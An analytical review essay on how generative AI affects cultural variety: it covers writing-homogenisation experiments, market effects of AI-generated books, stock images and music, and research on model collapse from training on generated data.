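With AI suggestions, Indian and American pieces on the same topic became more alike, and their average cosine similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54. To see how far each country's writing had shifted towards the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted pieces from one country with unaided pieces from the other. They measured the change as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22, and American writing towards unaided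 Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small. The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence, because the main one treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

The Indian writers' choice of subject changed little with suggestions, even though the tool's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. Sushi appeared in three of the 36 assisted Indian essays and none of the 24 unaided ones, but Christmas was hardly more common with suggestions (14%) than without (13%). An Indian public figure was chosen by 44% of writers with suggestions and 54% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

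The change in writing style was clearer. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a writer's country from an email requesting leave, which mentions no festivals or dishes. It was right 83% of the time for unaided emails and 60% for assisted ones. Since 36 of the 65 assisted writers were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. Corrected grammar can't explain much of this drop, because suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

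Some of the lost detail was cultural. One essay on Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, written without AI suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family and honouring cows. Another, written with suggestions, mentioned lamps, fireworks and repainting the house, but ended with "happiness and warmth". A participant writing about biryani without suggestions described the Malabar style, with nutmeg and a date chutney, while one who had suggestions praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

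With suggestions, the Indian writers also used more varied words in each essay, and their type-token ratio rose to the American level. At the same time, the two groups' essays became harder to tell apart.

### Paying writers to be original

Jo and Raghavan let people use a chatbot however they liked, whereas autocomplete lets a writer do little except accept or refuse suggestions. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories after planning them alone for up to five minutes. In the other, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera with given specifications. Half the people in each trial had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and had to consult it at least once.

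Within each half, some writers competed for a limited number of bonuses for the most original work, while the others could all earn a bonus by meeting a standard of technical quality. Jo and Raghavan's trials therefore can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of rewarding originality instead of technical quality.

Most people with access to the chatbot asked it for a complete draft at least once (91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers). The drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up in". But few people submitted a draft unchanged. By the embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the finished texts were.

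Even after editing, the AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than the unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons using embeddings. The story writers had recovered nearly all the variety in wording. Jo and Raghavan think the remaining similarity lies in narrative structure and style, even though these writers had planned their stories before they saw the chatbot. The pitches also stayed more alike in wording, probably because everyone had to describe the same camera in so few words.

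Rewarding originality clearly made the pitches more varied than rewarding quality did, on six of seven embedding measures. The stories mostly showed the same pattern, but the difference was not significant with only 50 people in each group. Writers paid for originality still used the chatbot but kept less of its text. In the median pitch, 67% of the three-word sequences came from the AI when writers were paid for originality, compared with 87% when they were paid for quality. Effort spent on prompts seemed to matter less, since story writers paid for originality spent up to 50% longer composing them but gained little variety.

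People who kept little AI text wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone. But the writers chose how much to keep, so this doesn't prove that keeping less would make a story more distinctive. One writer, a novelist who objected to AI in creative writing, would probably have written something unusual anyway. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, so practice alone may not teach writers to keep less.

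Another AI model gave the texts written for originality somewhat lower marks for technical quality. Even when Jo and Raghavan compared only pitches with the same mark, those written for originality were more varied, so the extra variety did not come simply from worse writing.

### The average effect, and whether it lasts

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) found a similar pattern across 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average increase in similarity of *d* = 0.334. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random similarity score from the AI users would exceed one from the others about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The result held under different methods of analysis, and a tendency to publish only positive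 findings did not explain it.

An earlier meta-analysis of 28 studies, with 8,214 participants, found a much larger loss of variety. The effect of AI on the diversity of people's ideas was −0.86, on nearly the same scale, which corresponds to 73%, compared with 59% in the later analysis. People's work was more creative with AI than without it (0.27), while AI by itself did about as well as people (−0.05, not significant). Doshi and Hauser's stories showed the same pattern, improving individually but becoming less varied as a collection.

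The two estimates of lost variety may differ partly because the analyses include different studies and tasks. The unit of measurement can also change the estimate substantially. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, similarity rose by 0.06 and the spread across individual pairs of essays was about 0.12, which makes *d* roughly 0.5. If a researcher first averaged each writer's similarity to everyone else, differences between individual pairs would partly cancel out. The spread might then fall to 0.06, which would double *d* for the same essays. The smaller estimate is probably the better guide to the typical effect on variety, because de Rooij and Biskjaer designed their whole analysis around that question and accounted for several results coming from the same study.

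AI increased the similarity of people's work more in tasks that restrict what a good answer can be about than in very open ones. A likely reason is that a narrow brief has fewer obvious answers, so the ones a model suggests most often make up a larger share of them. If so, the risk of similar work is greater for a book cover that must signal epic fantasy than for a picture of anything.

The pooled results from outside the laboratory also show a small loss of variety, according to PsyPost. It quotes de Rooij and Biskjaer comparing this loss to ordinary fixation on examples, made stronger because so many people use the same models at once.

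The effect may also persist after people stop using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer looked separately at the studies that tested this, and their results suggest that some of the similarity remains. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* cites one such study, by Zhou and colleagues, which found, according to its title, that individual creativity "fails to sustain" while similarity "keeps climbing". If that is typical, people who stop using AI would lose its help, but their work would still be more alike. The evidence is still thin, and nobody has shown that the similarity lasts for years.

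### As more people use the same tool

An average effect per user does not show how much variety a whole population loses. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity* supplies a formula for this. Suppose a fraction *x* of makers use AI. Two works picked at random are both unaided with probability (1 − *x*)², both assisted with probability *x*², and one of each otherwise. The average difference between works is therefore

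*V*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)² *V*_H + *x*² *V*_A + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *V*_M

where *V*_H is the average difference between two unaided works, *V*_A between two assisted works, and *V*_M between an unaided work and an assisted one.

If *V*_H and *V*_M are both 1 and *V*_A is 0.33, the formula reduces to 1 − 0.67*x*². The value of 0.33 comes from one of the study's tests, where the answers people copied from one model were about a third as varied as unaided ones.

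| Share of makers who copy the model's answer | Variety, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 25% | 96% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 75% | 62% |
| 100% | 33% |

The culture's variety fell by 4% when the first quarter of makers adopted the tool, and by 29 percentage points when the last quarter did. A critic who surveyed the field early on would find almost nothing wrong. Early adopters reduce variety only slightly because most of the works around theirs are still unaided, and the loss grows as more assisted works appear alongside one another.

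The study combined works from separate groups to represent different levels of adoption. To check this method, it also let people choose whether to accept a ready-made answer. Half of them did, and the resulting collection was 84% as varied as an unaided one, close to the 83% in the example. The formula assumes that people don't influence one another. If unaided writers pick up the model's habits from what they read, variety would fall faster.

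### When variety survived

AI does not always make a collection less varied, even when everyone uses it. In one task from the same study, people had to explain why the stars might be vanishing one by one. Those working alone suggested, for example, that aliens were draining the stars' energy or that the world was an illusion whose artist was erasing them. A single model repeatedly suggested dark matter drifting across the galaxy. Three people then took sets of 20 answers to two such tasks and grouped the answers that expressed the same idea.

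| How the 20 answers came about | Average number of distinct ideas |
|---|---|
| People worked alone | 7.5 |
| One model wrote them | 1.8 |
| Ten models with varied personas wrote them | 7.2 |
| One model suggested ideas, people wrote the answers | 7.7 |
| Ten models with varied personas suggested ideas, people wrote the answers | 8.5 |

Answers stayed varied when people wrote them themselves or when the suggestions came from many sources. They were slightly more varied than unaided work, but with so few sets, that difference could be chance. In the main experiments, people who wrote from one model's ideas produced more varied explanations than people working alone, but slightly less varied stories.

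This looks inconsistent with Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI ideas made stories more alike. The size of the suggestion may explain the difference. Their writers received a three-sentence story outline, while *Dynamics of Collective Diversity* gave people phrases of three to five words. An outline determines the setting, the problem and perhaps the ending, but a phrase leaves nearly all of that to the writer. Varied sources have also helped in other work, such as Wan and Kalman's experiment with ten AI characters.

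Offering people only ideas preserved variety but helped them less than offering a finished answer. When people could choose whether to accept the AI's help, the group offered a finished answer produced work that raters scored 24% higher than unaided work, in 40% less time. The group offered only ideas saved 12% of the time and scored slightly lower than people working alone. Yet 67% of those offered ideas accepted them, compared with only 50% of those offered a finished answer. With 50 people in each group, the gap may be due to chance, but it suggests that many people want to do the writing themselves, even when copying would be faster and earn higher scores.

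### Changes in style and changes in ideas

Sourati and colleagues had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT. Polishing brought plain and ornate writing closer together, reducing the variance of a writing-complexity score by 21–50% across the texts and models they studied. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical distance of a text from the average shrank by less, about 11–29%.

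Of the rewritten texts, 87% had a similarity score above 0.95 with the original, which suggests that they kept their meaning, although a rewrite could easily lose an irony or a doubt without lowering the score much. In *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds*, Jared Perlo of NBC News reports research in which heavy users of language models gave answers that differed in meaning from those of light users and non-users. That study concerned people writing with AI, while Sourati and colleagues had models rewrite finished texts. A person who drafts with a chatbot may adopt its argument before forming their own.

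Polishing also hides some of an author's traits. Computer models that predict these traits were six percentage points less accurate on average after polishing, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). For example, the link between pronouns and extraversion weakened, but the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism remained. Such habits are part of a novelist's voice, and a polishing tool may make them less distinctive without changing the plot.

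When a model rewrites a set of texts, some features can become more varied while others become more alike. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three instructions. Variance in how the essays held together fell by 70–78%, but the range of perspectives they considered became more varied. Depth of argument became less varied when the instructions asked only for a better essay, but more varied when they specifically asked for counterarguments and rebuttals. A model judged these features, and students had no chance to reject changes, so the experiment shows how the instructions affect a text, not what a class would hand in.

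Smoother transitions in every essay might be a benefit, since few readers value differences in how well paragraphs connect. The results from Jo and Raghavan's stories are more worrying for culture. In those stories, the wording became varied again but the deeper similarity remained, the reverse of what happened when models polished finished texts. This is probably because Sourati and colleagues gave the model completed work whose content was already settled, while most of Jo and Raghavan's writers edited a draft that the model had written.

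### Published writing

Experiments can't show whether these effects have reached the writing people publish. Sourati and colleagues found that variation in Reddit stories and research abstracts fell gradually after ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if writers took up the tool over months and it made their published work more alike. In local news, they estimated a sudden drop at the release date as well as a gradual fall. Few newsrooms are likely to have changed their habits overnight, so something else may have contributed to the sudden drop.

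Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for words that models use more often than people do. For each language, he took up to 100,000 sentences from news published in 2020 and 2021, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first half of each, and compared its continuation with the journalist's. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with similar meanings were among these words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Chinese, Finnish and Turkish.

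Juzek then counted how often real news used the 20 words that the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, and the average change across all 34 was a 15.1% rise. Words that the model and the journalists used equally often fell by 4.5%. The overused words rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but they became rarer in eight languages, including a drop of about 30% in Japanese. With the top 50 words instead of the top 20, the average rise was 9.9%.

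The mix of news sites in the collection changed over time, and Juzek could not correct for that. Some of the words were already slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT. The counts also don't distinguish journalists who picked up a model's vocabulary from sites that published machine-written articles, and only the first would be a change in how people write. Which words a model favours also depends partly on the company that made it. The ranking from GPT-4.1 mini had a correlation of 0.85 with that from Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only 0.46 with that from Google's Gemini.

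Juzek acknowledges that even a real shift towards these words need not make news less varied. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) compared English online news from 2018 and 2024. Words typical of language models had become more common, but one measure of vocabulary showed more variety and the others barely changed. A reporter who replaces the tenth "said" in an article with "emphasized" makes its vocabulary slightly richer. If reporters everywhere do the same, their articles also become slightly more alike, but a measure of vocabulary would record only the first change.

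## What a flood of cheap works does to creative markets

Generative media change how many works reach the public and how alike they are. More attempts make it more likely that someone produces an excellent book or song. But people have little more time to read and listen than before, so each work also competes with more works for their attention.

### More attempts and more rivals

Nobody can reliably predict which new work people will love, so economists often treat each one as a random draw. Suppose the appeal of works follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the works are spread. The expected appeal of the best of *n* works is then

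best = μ + σ*m_n*

where *m_n* grows slowly with *n*. It is 2.51 for 100 works and 2.88 for 300, so tripling the number of works raises the expected best by 0.37 standard deviations. If the average falls by more than that at the same time, the best work gets worse. A narrower spread can also cancel the gain. If the average stays the same but σ shrinks by 13%, the best of 300 is no better than the best of 100 was.

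Works further down the ranking gain more from extra attempts. The table shows what happens when the number of works triples and the average falls by half a standard deviation.

| Expected appeal, in standard deviations from the old average | 100 works | 300 works with a lower average |
|---|---|---|
| Best work | 2.51 | 2.38 |
| 20th best | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| 50th best | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The best work is slightly worse but the 50th best is much better, so someone who reads only the few most popular books loses a little, and someone who reads fifty a year gains.

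This calculation assumes that AI changes every work. Suppose instead that 200 AI works are added to 100 unchanged human works. If the AI works are on average 0.75 standard deviations below the human ones, the overall average still falls by half a standard deviation, but the best of the 300 cannot be worse than the best of the original 100. The best work does become harder to find. A reader who tries ten works at random has a 10% chance of trying the best of 100, but only a 3.3% chance of trying the best of 300. Reviews and bestseller lists help, but AI works compete for places there too. This example also assumes that people can still afford to make the 100 human works.

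### Three times as many books

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) looked for these effects among the roughly ten million English-language ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. They randomly sampled 331,360 titles from 30 categories, such as romance and travel. For 48,193 of them, they ran a preview of about 1,000 words through Pangram's AI detector.

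New releases held steady at about 100,000 a month until the middle of 2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. The share with detected AI text was close to zero through 2022, then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. These shares are about what one would expect if AI accounted for all the growth since 2022. Travel book releases grew fastest, with about nine times as many in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022.

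Amazon doesn't publish sales for each book, so Reimers and Waldfogel counted readers' ratings and adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. By this measure, AI books were used about 61% less than other books released in the same category and month. They also got lower star ratings.

Average use fell as the number of new books grew, but the change varied by rank. Use of the 200 most-used new books in each category and month showed no clear change. Books ranked below 200th were used more than books at the same rank had been before, and the gains were largest beyond about 600th. This roughly matches the table above, which shows little or no benefit at the top and more in the middle.

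Most of the gap between AI books and other books comes from who uses AI. Newcomers used it in more than 40% of their books, compared with about 10% for authors who had published before 2023. Among those established authors, the less successful ones used it more. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only 35–40% of the gap remained. The gap also shrank between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the models improved.

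### What readers gain

Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of the benefit to readers has changed a great deal between versions. They measure it as consumer surplus, the value buyers get from books beyond what they pay. In January 2026, they first estimated that AI could eventually raise this surplus by a quarter to a half. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the research, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), gives much lower figures, and the May revision gives even lower ones for 2023 and 2024.

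| Version | What it compares | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Book production with AI and before it, in the long run | +25% to +50% |
| NBER summary, May 2026 | Books from 2023–2025 and from 2020–2022 | about +5% |
| NBER summary, May 2026 | The same, at the peak rate of releases | about +10% |
| May 2026 revision | 2023 releases with and without the AI books | +0.4% |
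| May 2026 revision | 2024 releases with and without the AI books | +3.3% |
| May 2026 revision | 2025 releases with and without the AI books | +7.2% |

The summary also estimates that surplus would have fallen by 13% if the average had dropped without any increase in the number of books. The cutoff between books that gained and books that didn't has also changed, from the top 100 in the first version to the top 200 in May. The abstract of the latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), says that AI books raised surplus "only modestly" and gives no percentage.

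The May estimates could not have been negative. In the simplest version of the model behind them, a book with appeal δ_*j* adds to a total, and surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ *e*^δ_*j*)

Every extra book adds to the sum, however bad it is. Reimers and Waldfogel's version allows books to be substitutes for one another, which reduces the gain but cannot reverse it. The gain for 2025 ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how closely readers regard books as substitutes. The model has no term for the time readers spend getting past books they don't want.

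In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) model clutter as a loss to each buyer of β ln(1 + η*D*), where *D* is the volume of AI works, β is how much the clutter bothers people and η is a scaling factor. When β is low, more AI output always makes society better off. When β is high, society gains at first and then loses as the volume grows. They recommend a tax on the volume of AI output, but they chose the values of β for their simulations, and nobody has measured it for books. Reimers and Waldfogel's estimates are therefore best read as the benefit to readers before subtracting any loss from having to search through the clutter.

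### Whether human authors lose money

Dilution is a fall in attention or revenue per work because works multiply faster than the audience's time and money. Average revenue per book can fall this way without any human author losing money. Suppose 100 human-written books earn $1,000 each, and 200 AI books arrive and earn $100 each. If readers buy the AI books with additional money, average revenue per book falls to $400, but the human-written books earn as much as before. If the $20,000 comes out of sales of the human-written books, they earn $800 each and the average falls to $333. A study has to track human-written books separately to find out whether dilution hurts their authors.

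*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* studies 14,419 self-published genre novels, such as romances and thrillers, released between January 2023 and March 2026. A large publisher supplied daily Amazon sales data up to June 2026. The sample leaves out books that hardly sold. The study ran its AI detector on the full text of each novel instead of a preview.

| Group, by share of text detected as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
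|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to a quarter | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than a quarter | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with substantial AI text sold relatively poorly, but their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, counting sales up to 90 days after release. By then, books with at least some AI text held about 40% of the top 25 places in each genre's ranking of sampled books. The most successful author name earned $1.7 million, before Amazon's cut, from eight books with substantial AI text.

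The paper's most striking figures are the least informative because the sample begins with books released in January 2023. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the running total of released books grew 38.3-fold and the number of books with sales in the quarter grew 19.2-fold, but revenue for the quarter grew only 8.9-fold. If authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the running total would still have grown 13-fold, because it would have covered 13 quarters of releases instead of one. The actual 38.3-fold growth means the average quarter had about three times as many releases as the first, which fits Reimers and Waldfogel's tripling fairly well.

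The comparison with revenue has a similar problem. In the first quarter every book in the sample was new, and by 2026 most were months or years old. Books usually sell best around their release, so revenue per book would probably have fallen even without AI.

A fairer comparison in the same paper counts only revenue from pre-orders and each book's first 90 days on sale. From 2023 books to 2025 books, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genre groups. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven. The paper concludes that the decline isn't only due to poorly selling AI books lowering the average.

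This is good evidence that human-written genre novels earned less, but weaker evidence that AI was the reason. Revenue per book rose in 2024 for books with and without AI text, even though AI was already spreading. Among the eight groups, the exception to the decline was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where books with no AI text earned 35% more in 2025 than in 2023. AI text spread latest and least in that group, so the paper treats the increase as evidence against a general slump, but a fashion for fantasy could also explain it.

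The paper also finds that books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places where AI books were rarest and about 63% where they were most common. Some of this difference is automatic, since a larger number of AI books would take more places even if no human author lost a sale. The results for Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's unlimited borrowing subscription, are more informative. In genres with more books on the service, the lead of human-written books over AI ones was about eight percentage points smaller. Perhaps readers are more willing to try an unfamiliar book when it costs nothing extra, but genres also differ in many other ways that might explain the result.

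### Where the book studies agree

Both book studies find that the typical AI book sells worse than other books, but that the gap is shrinking. One estimates that AI books make up 20% of recent releases, and the other estimates over half. These estimates need not conflict, because the smaller one covers only fiction that sold at least one copy, counts only books with more than a quarter AI text, and includes early 2023, when there was little AI text. Reimers and Waldfogel found most AI text in travel, computing and business books.

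The studies disagree about harm to human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced established authors. They find that use of human-written books held steady and that authors active before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards. According to the latest abstract, those authors' output without AI also stayed stable. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, however, finds that human-written novels earned less.

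Both can be right, because an author can publish as many books as before and earn less from each. Some might publish more to make up the difference. Ratings don't measure revenue, which depends on price, and a loss in genre fiction might not show up in an average over 30 categories. The steady use of human-written books doesn't rule out a loss either. If weaker authors switched to AI, average use of the remaining authors' books should have risen. It stayed level, so something may have pulled it down.

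The result for the top 25 places is also consistent with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that the most popular books didn't become more popular. If an AI thriller takes a human-written thriller's place in the ranking and sells about as many copies, readers have a bestseller they like about as much, but one human author loses a good income.

American courts are interested in market dilution because it may affect whether companies can legally train models on books without permission. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge suggested that dilution could decide such a case, but found that the authors who sued had not provided evidence of it. The new paper provides some, though it describes its comparisons as associations.

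Neither study measures whether the extra books differ from one another. The paper on genre novels does measure borrowed language, by counting phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. One example is "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". Such phrases made up 41.6% of the text in the 200 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 37.2% in the top human-written ones and 19.1% in a set of prize-winning or shortlisted books. Among the AI books, those with more of this language earned more. Bestsellers of both kinds therefore rely heavily on existing phrases, the AI ones slightly more. The prize-winners belong to other kinds of fiction, so their much lower share may have more to do with genre than with originality.

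### A picture market with a comparison group

The best field evidence on variety comes from stock images, which journalists and businesses license for articles and advertisements. In December 2022, one of the largest stock image sites began accepting AI images if sellers labelled them. It still banned AI images featuring real brands, mainly because of copyright. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) used branded images as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences design. They treated each of 1,841 search terms, such as "tennis ball" or the name of a car maker, as a separate market, with about 3.3 million images in total.

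| Effect of admitting AI images | Change |
|---|---|
| Artists adding images each month | +88% |
| Artists adding images made without AI | −23% |
| New images each month | +78% |
| Images sold | +39% |
| Predicted appeal of new images | about +2% |
| Variety of new images | +28% to +35% |

AI clearly crowded out human work here. Nearly a quarter of the artists who worked without AI stopped contributing, and sales of their kind of image fell substantially. The number of images grew faster than sales, so each image's chance of selling fell by roughly a fifth. In small markets for unusual subjects, AI took over production almost completely.

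At the same time, people bought more images, and both the new images and the ones they bought became more varied and more appealing by Goldberg and Lam's measures. Some of the improvement in appeal came from human-made images, probably because weaker artists had left. Sales grew by the largest percentage in the small markets.

These results are the strongest field evidence against a simple story of cultural decline. Unlike the earlier studies of change over time, this one has a comparison group that AI had not reached. Sellers had to label AI images or risk losing their accounts, so the results don't depend mainly on estimates from an outside detector. Every image cost the same, so buyers did not choose AI images because they were cheaper. The buyers were also spending real money, unlike volunteers rating stories in an experiment.

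The measure of variety has a serious gap, however, because it doesn't capture how much the new images differ from one another. For each search term, Goldberg and Lam averaged the embeddings of the pre-AI images, then measured how far each new image was from that average. Suppose the old tennis-ball images lie at −1 and 1 on some scale, so each is 1 away from their average of 0. If every new image lies at 3, the measure triples even though the new images are identical.

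The measure could also miss growing similarity across subjects. If AI gave tennis balls, kitchens and thunderstorms the same glossy light, each subject's new images would differ from its older ones while the site as a whole became more uniform. Calculating the Vendi score of each month's new images, both within each subject and across all of them, would show whether this happened.

The measure of appeal also gives higher scores to images that resemble earlier successes, because it comes from a program trained on which images sold before AI arrived.

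Other features of the site make the result hard to apply elsewhere. People and software check every submission and reject images that are too similar to existing ones, and buyers prefer pictures that nobody has used yet. Amazon's bookshop filters submissions less strictly, and its readers often want books like those they have already read. The study may also overstate the loss of human work. Some artists may have moved from ordinary subjects, where AI was now competing with them, to branded ones, where it was not, which would have increased output in the comparison group.

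Human output fell on the image site but not in Reimers and Waldfogel's data on books. This may be because someone licensing a picture of a tennis ball usually doesn't care who made it, while a reader may follow a favourite novelist from book to book.

### Uploads and listening in music

In music, the supply of works can far outgrow their audience. Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, checks new uploads with its own AI detector. In April 2026 it received almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of uploads (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). In June they made up more than half of a day's uploads for the first time (Deezer, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). The latest figures, from October, are in Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

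| AI-generated music on Deezer | Figure |
|---|---|
| New tracks a day | nearly 90,000 |
| Share of uploads | more than 50% on peak days |
| Share of streams | 1–3% |
| Share of those streams that were fraudulent in 2025 | up to 85% |

In streaming fraud, someone uploads tracks and has software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. Across Deezer, 8% of all streams were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% of the plays of AI tracks are still fake, human plays of those tracks make up only about 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Royalties come from a shared pool, so fake plays would take money from musicians even though nobody is listening. Deezer says it excludes the fraudulent streams it detects when dividing the pool.

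Deezer says so few people hear AI tracks because it leaves the ones it detects out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, so these figures don't show that listeners reject AI music. In July it also said it would delete AI tracks that uploaders use for fraud and those that nobody has played for six months.

People come across AI music on services other than Deezer. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Among streaming users surveyed in eight countries, 74% believed they had none. A playlist may hold hundreds of tracks, so the 57% figure is weak evidence of how much AI music these people play. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, which gives it a reason to publicise the problem.

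The flood of AI tracks on Deezer has so far cost musicians little, mainly because of how the company chose to handle recommendations and payments. A service that promoted AI tracks or paid for fake plays could see much more dilution from the same number of uploads.

### Paying for what is scarce

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, uses a mathematical model to ask how a platform should pay creators when it can't tell AI work from human work. Each creator has a favourite kind of work and can make it by hand at a cost *c*. Alternatively, the creator can take whatever an AI model produces, at no cost, or make nothing. If a share *p* of the audience wants a certain kind of work and that kind makes up a share *q* of what is available, each such work earns its creator

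(1 − γ)(*p*/*q*)^α

where γ is the platform's share of revenue and α, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly earnings fall as a kind becomes crowded.

Suppose there are only two kinds of song, dance tracks and ballads, and half the audience wants each. The AI model produces dance tracks 90% of the time. If every creator uses it and α is 0.5, a dance track earns 0.75 before the platform takes its share and a ballad earns 2.24. Listeners engage with the platform about 11% less than they would if the mix of songs matched their tastes, because ballads are scarce.

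Because ballads are scarce, their writers have some reason to work by hand. A ballad earns 2.24, while a random AI song earns 0.89 on average. If creators keep half the revenue, writing a ballad by hand is more profitable than using AI when it costs less than 0.67. Above that cost, ballad writers use AI like everyone else, and ballads stay scarce.

Chaimanowong recommends that the platform share part of its revenue with some creators through a bonus that doesn't depend on how they made the work. In the example, the platform could pay a bonus for every ballad. Someone who writes ballads by hand would receive it every time, and someone who takes whatever the AI produces would receive it one time in ten. The bonus would therefore favour human work without an AI detector. A fund that pays creators according to how much they upload would instead reward mass-produced work. Chaimanowong shows that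 a suitable scheme can increase both the amount of valuable human work and the platform's profit.

The result depends on AI users accepting a random output. In practice, anyone can type "a slow ballad about a lighthouse" and collect the bonus. The model also treats all works of the same kind as equally good, so a careless ballad would earn as much as a moving one. If AI users can choose what they make with almost no effort, the bonus would still give listeners more ballads, but it would no longer favour people who write them by hand.

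## What happens when outputs feed the next generation

A generated book can affect a culture even if nobody buys it, because a developer may train the next model on it. If people do buy it, a young novelist may learn the conventions of the thriller from it. This feedback could make the effects of generative media last much longer than the works.

AI output can feed into later work in three ways that people often confuse. Developers can train a model on the output of earlier models, a system can take its own output as its next input without further training, and people can learn their craft from work that AI made or helped to make. Results about models don't automatically apply to people, who can look elsewhere for ideas.

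### Training on generated work

Model collapse is the loss of rare content and quality in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. The best-known study, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), shows that rare content can disappear even if every model learns perfectly.

Suppose one work in a thousand is about a glacier, and a perfect model reproduces that share. If it writes 1,000 works to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them is about a glacier (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). The successor then has no examples of glaciers, and neither it nor any later model can bring the subject back. Other subjects disappear in the same way, usually the rarest first, until only one is left. The chance that a given subject is the one left equals its original share of the works.

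Real models add errors of their own. Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue every passage to produce an artificial collection of the same size, trained the next model on that collection, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles gave a perplexity of 34, and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. After nine generations, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

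Later models produced more of the text that the original model rated as most likely, along with some text that it would never have produced. Part of the narrowing probably came from the researchers' use of beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of picking one at random.

In a second version of the experiment, they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, and performance fell only slightly.

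### Keeping the human work

Developers usually keep their old data when they collect more, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. They used a simple linear model to show why the difference matters. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, every generation adds as much error as the first. If all the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/*i* of the total by generation *i*, and it adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first. The total error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65 times the error added by the first generation.

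| What each new model trains on | Error after 10 generations (first model = 1) | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 10 | 100 |
| Only the previous model's output, but more of it each time | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data plus all later output | at most 1.55 | at most 1.64 |

Experiments with larger models mostly gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories. Test error rose when generated stories replaced the originals, but not when the generated stories were added to the originals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so this test provides little evidence about how well the variety in human writing survives.

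They also trained models on photographs of celebrities' faces. When generated faces replaced the photographs, the models ended up producing a single face. When generated faces accumulated alongside the photographs, the models' faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but seemed to lose some rarer details, such as glasses and accessories.

New data from the web mix human and generated work, and no detector separates them reliably. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a model that keeps adding such mixed batches to its data without distinguishing real from generated. The model only has to estimate the average and spread of a bell curve. Its estimates eventually become accurate if a fixed share of each batch is real, however small, and even if that share shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

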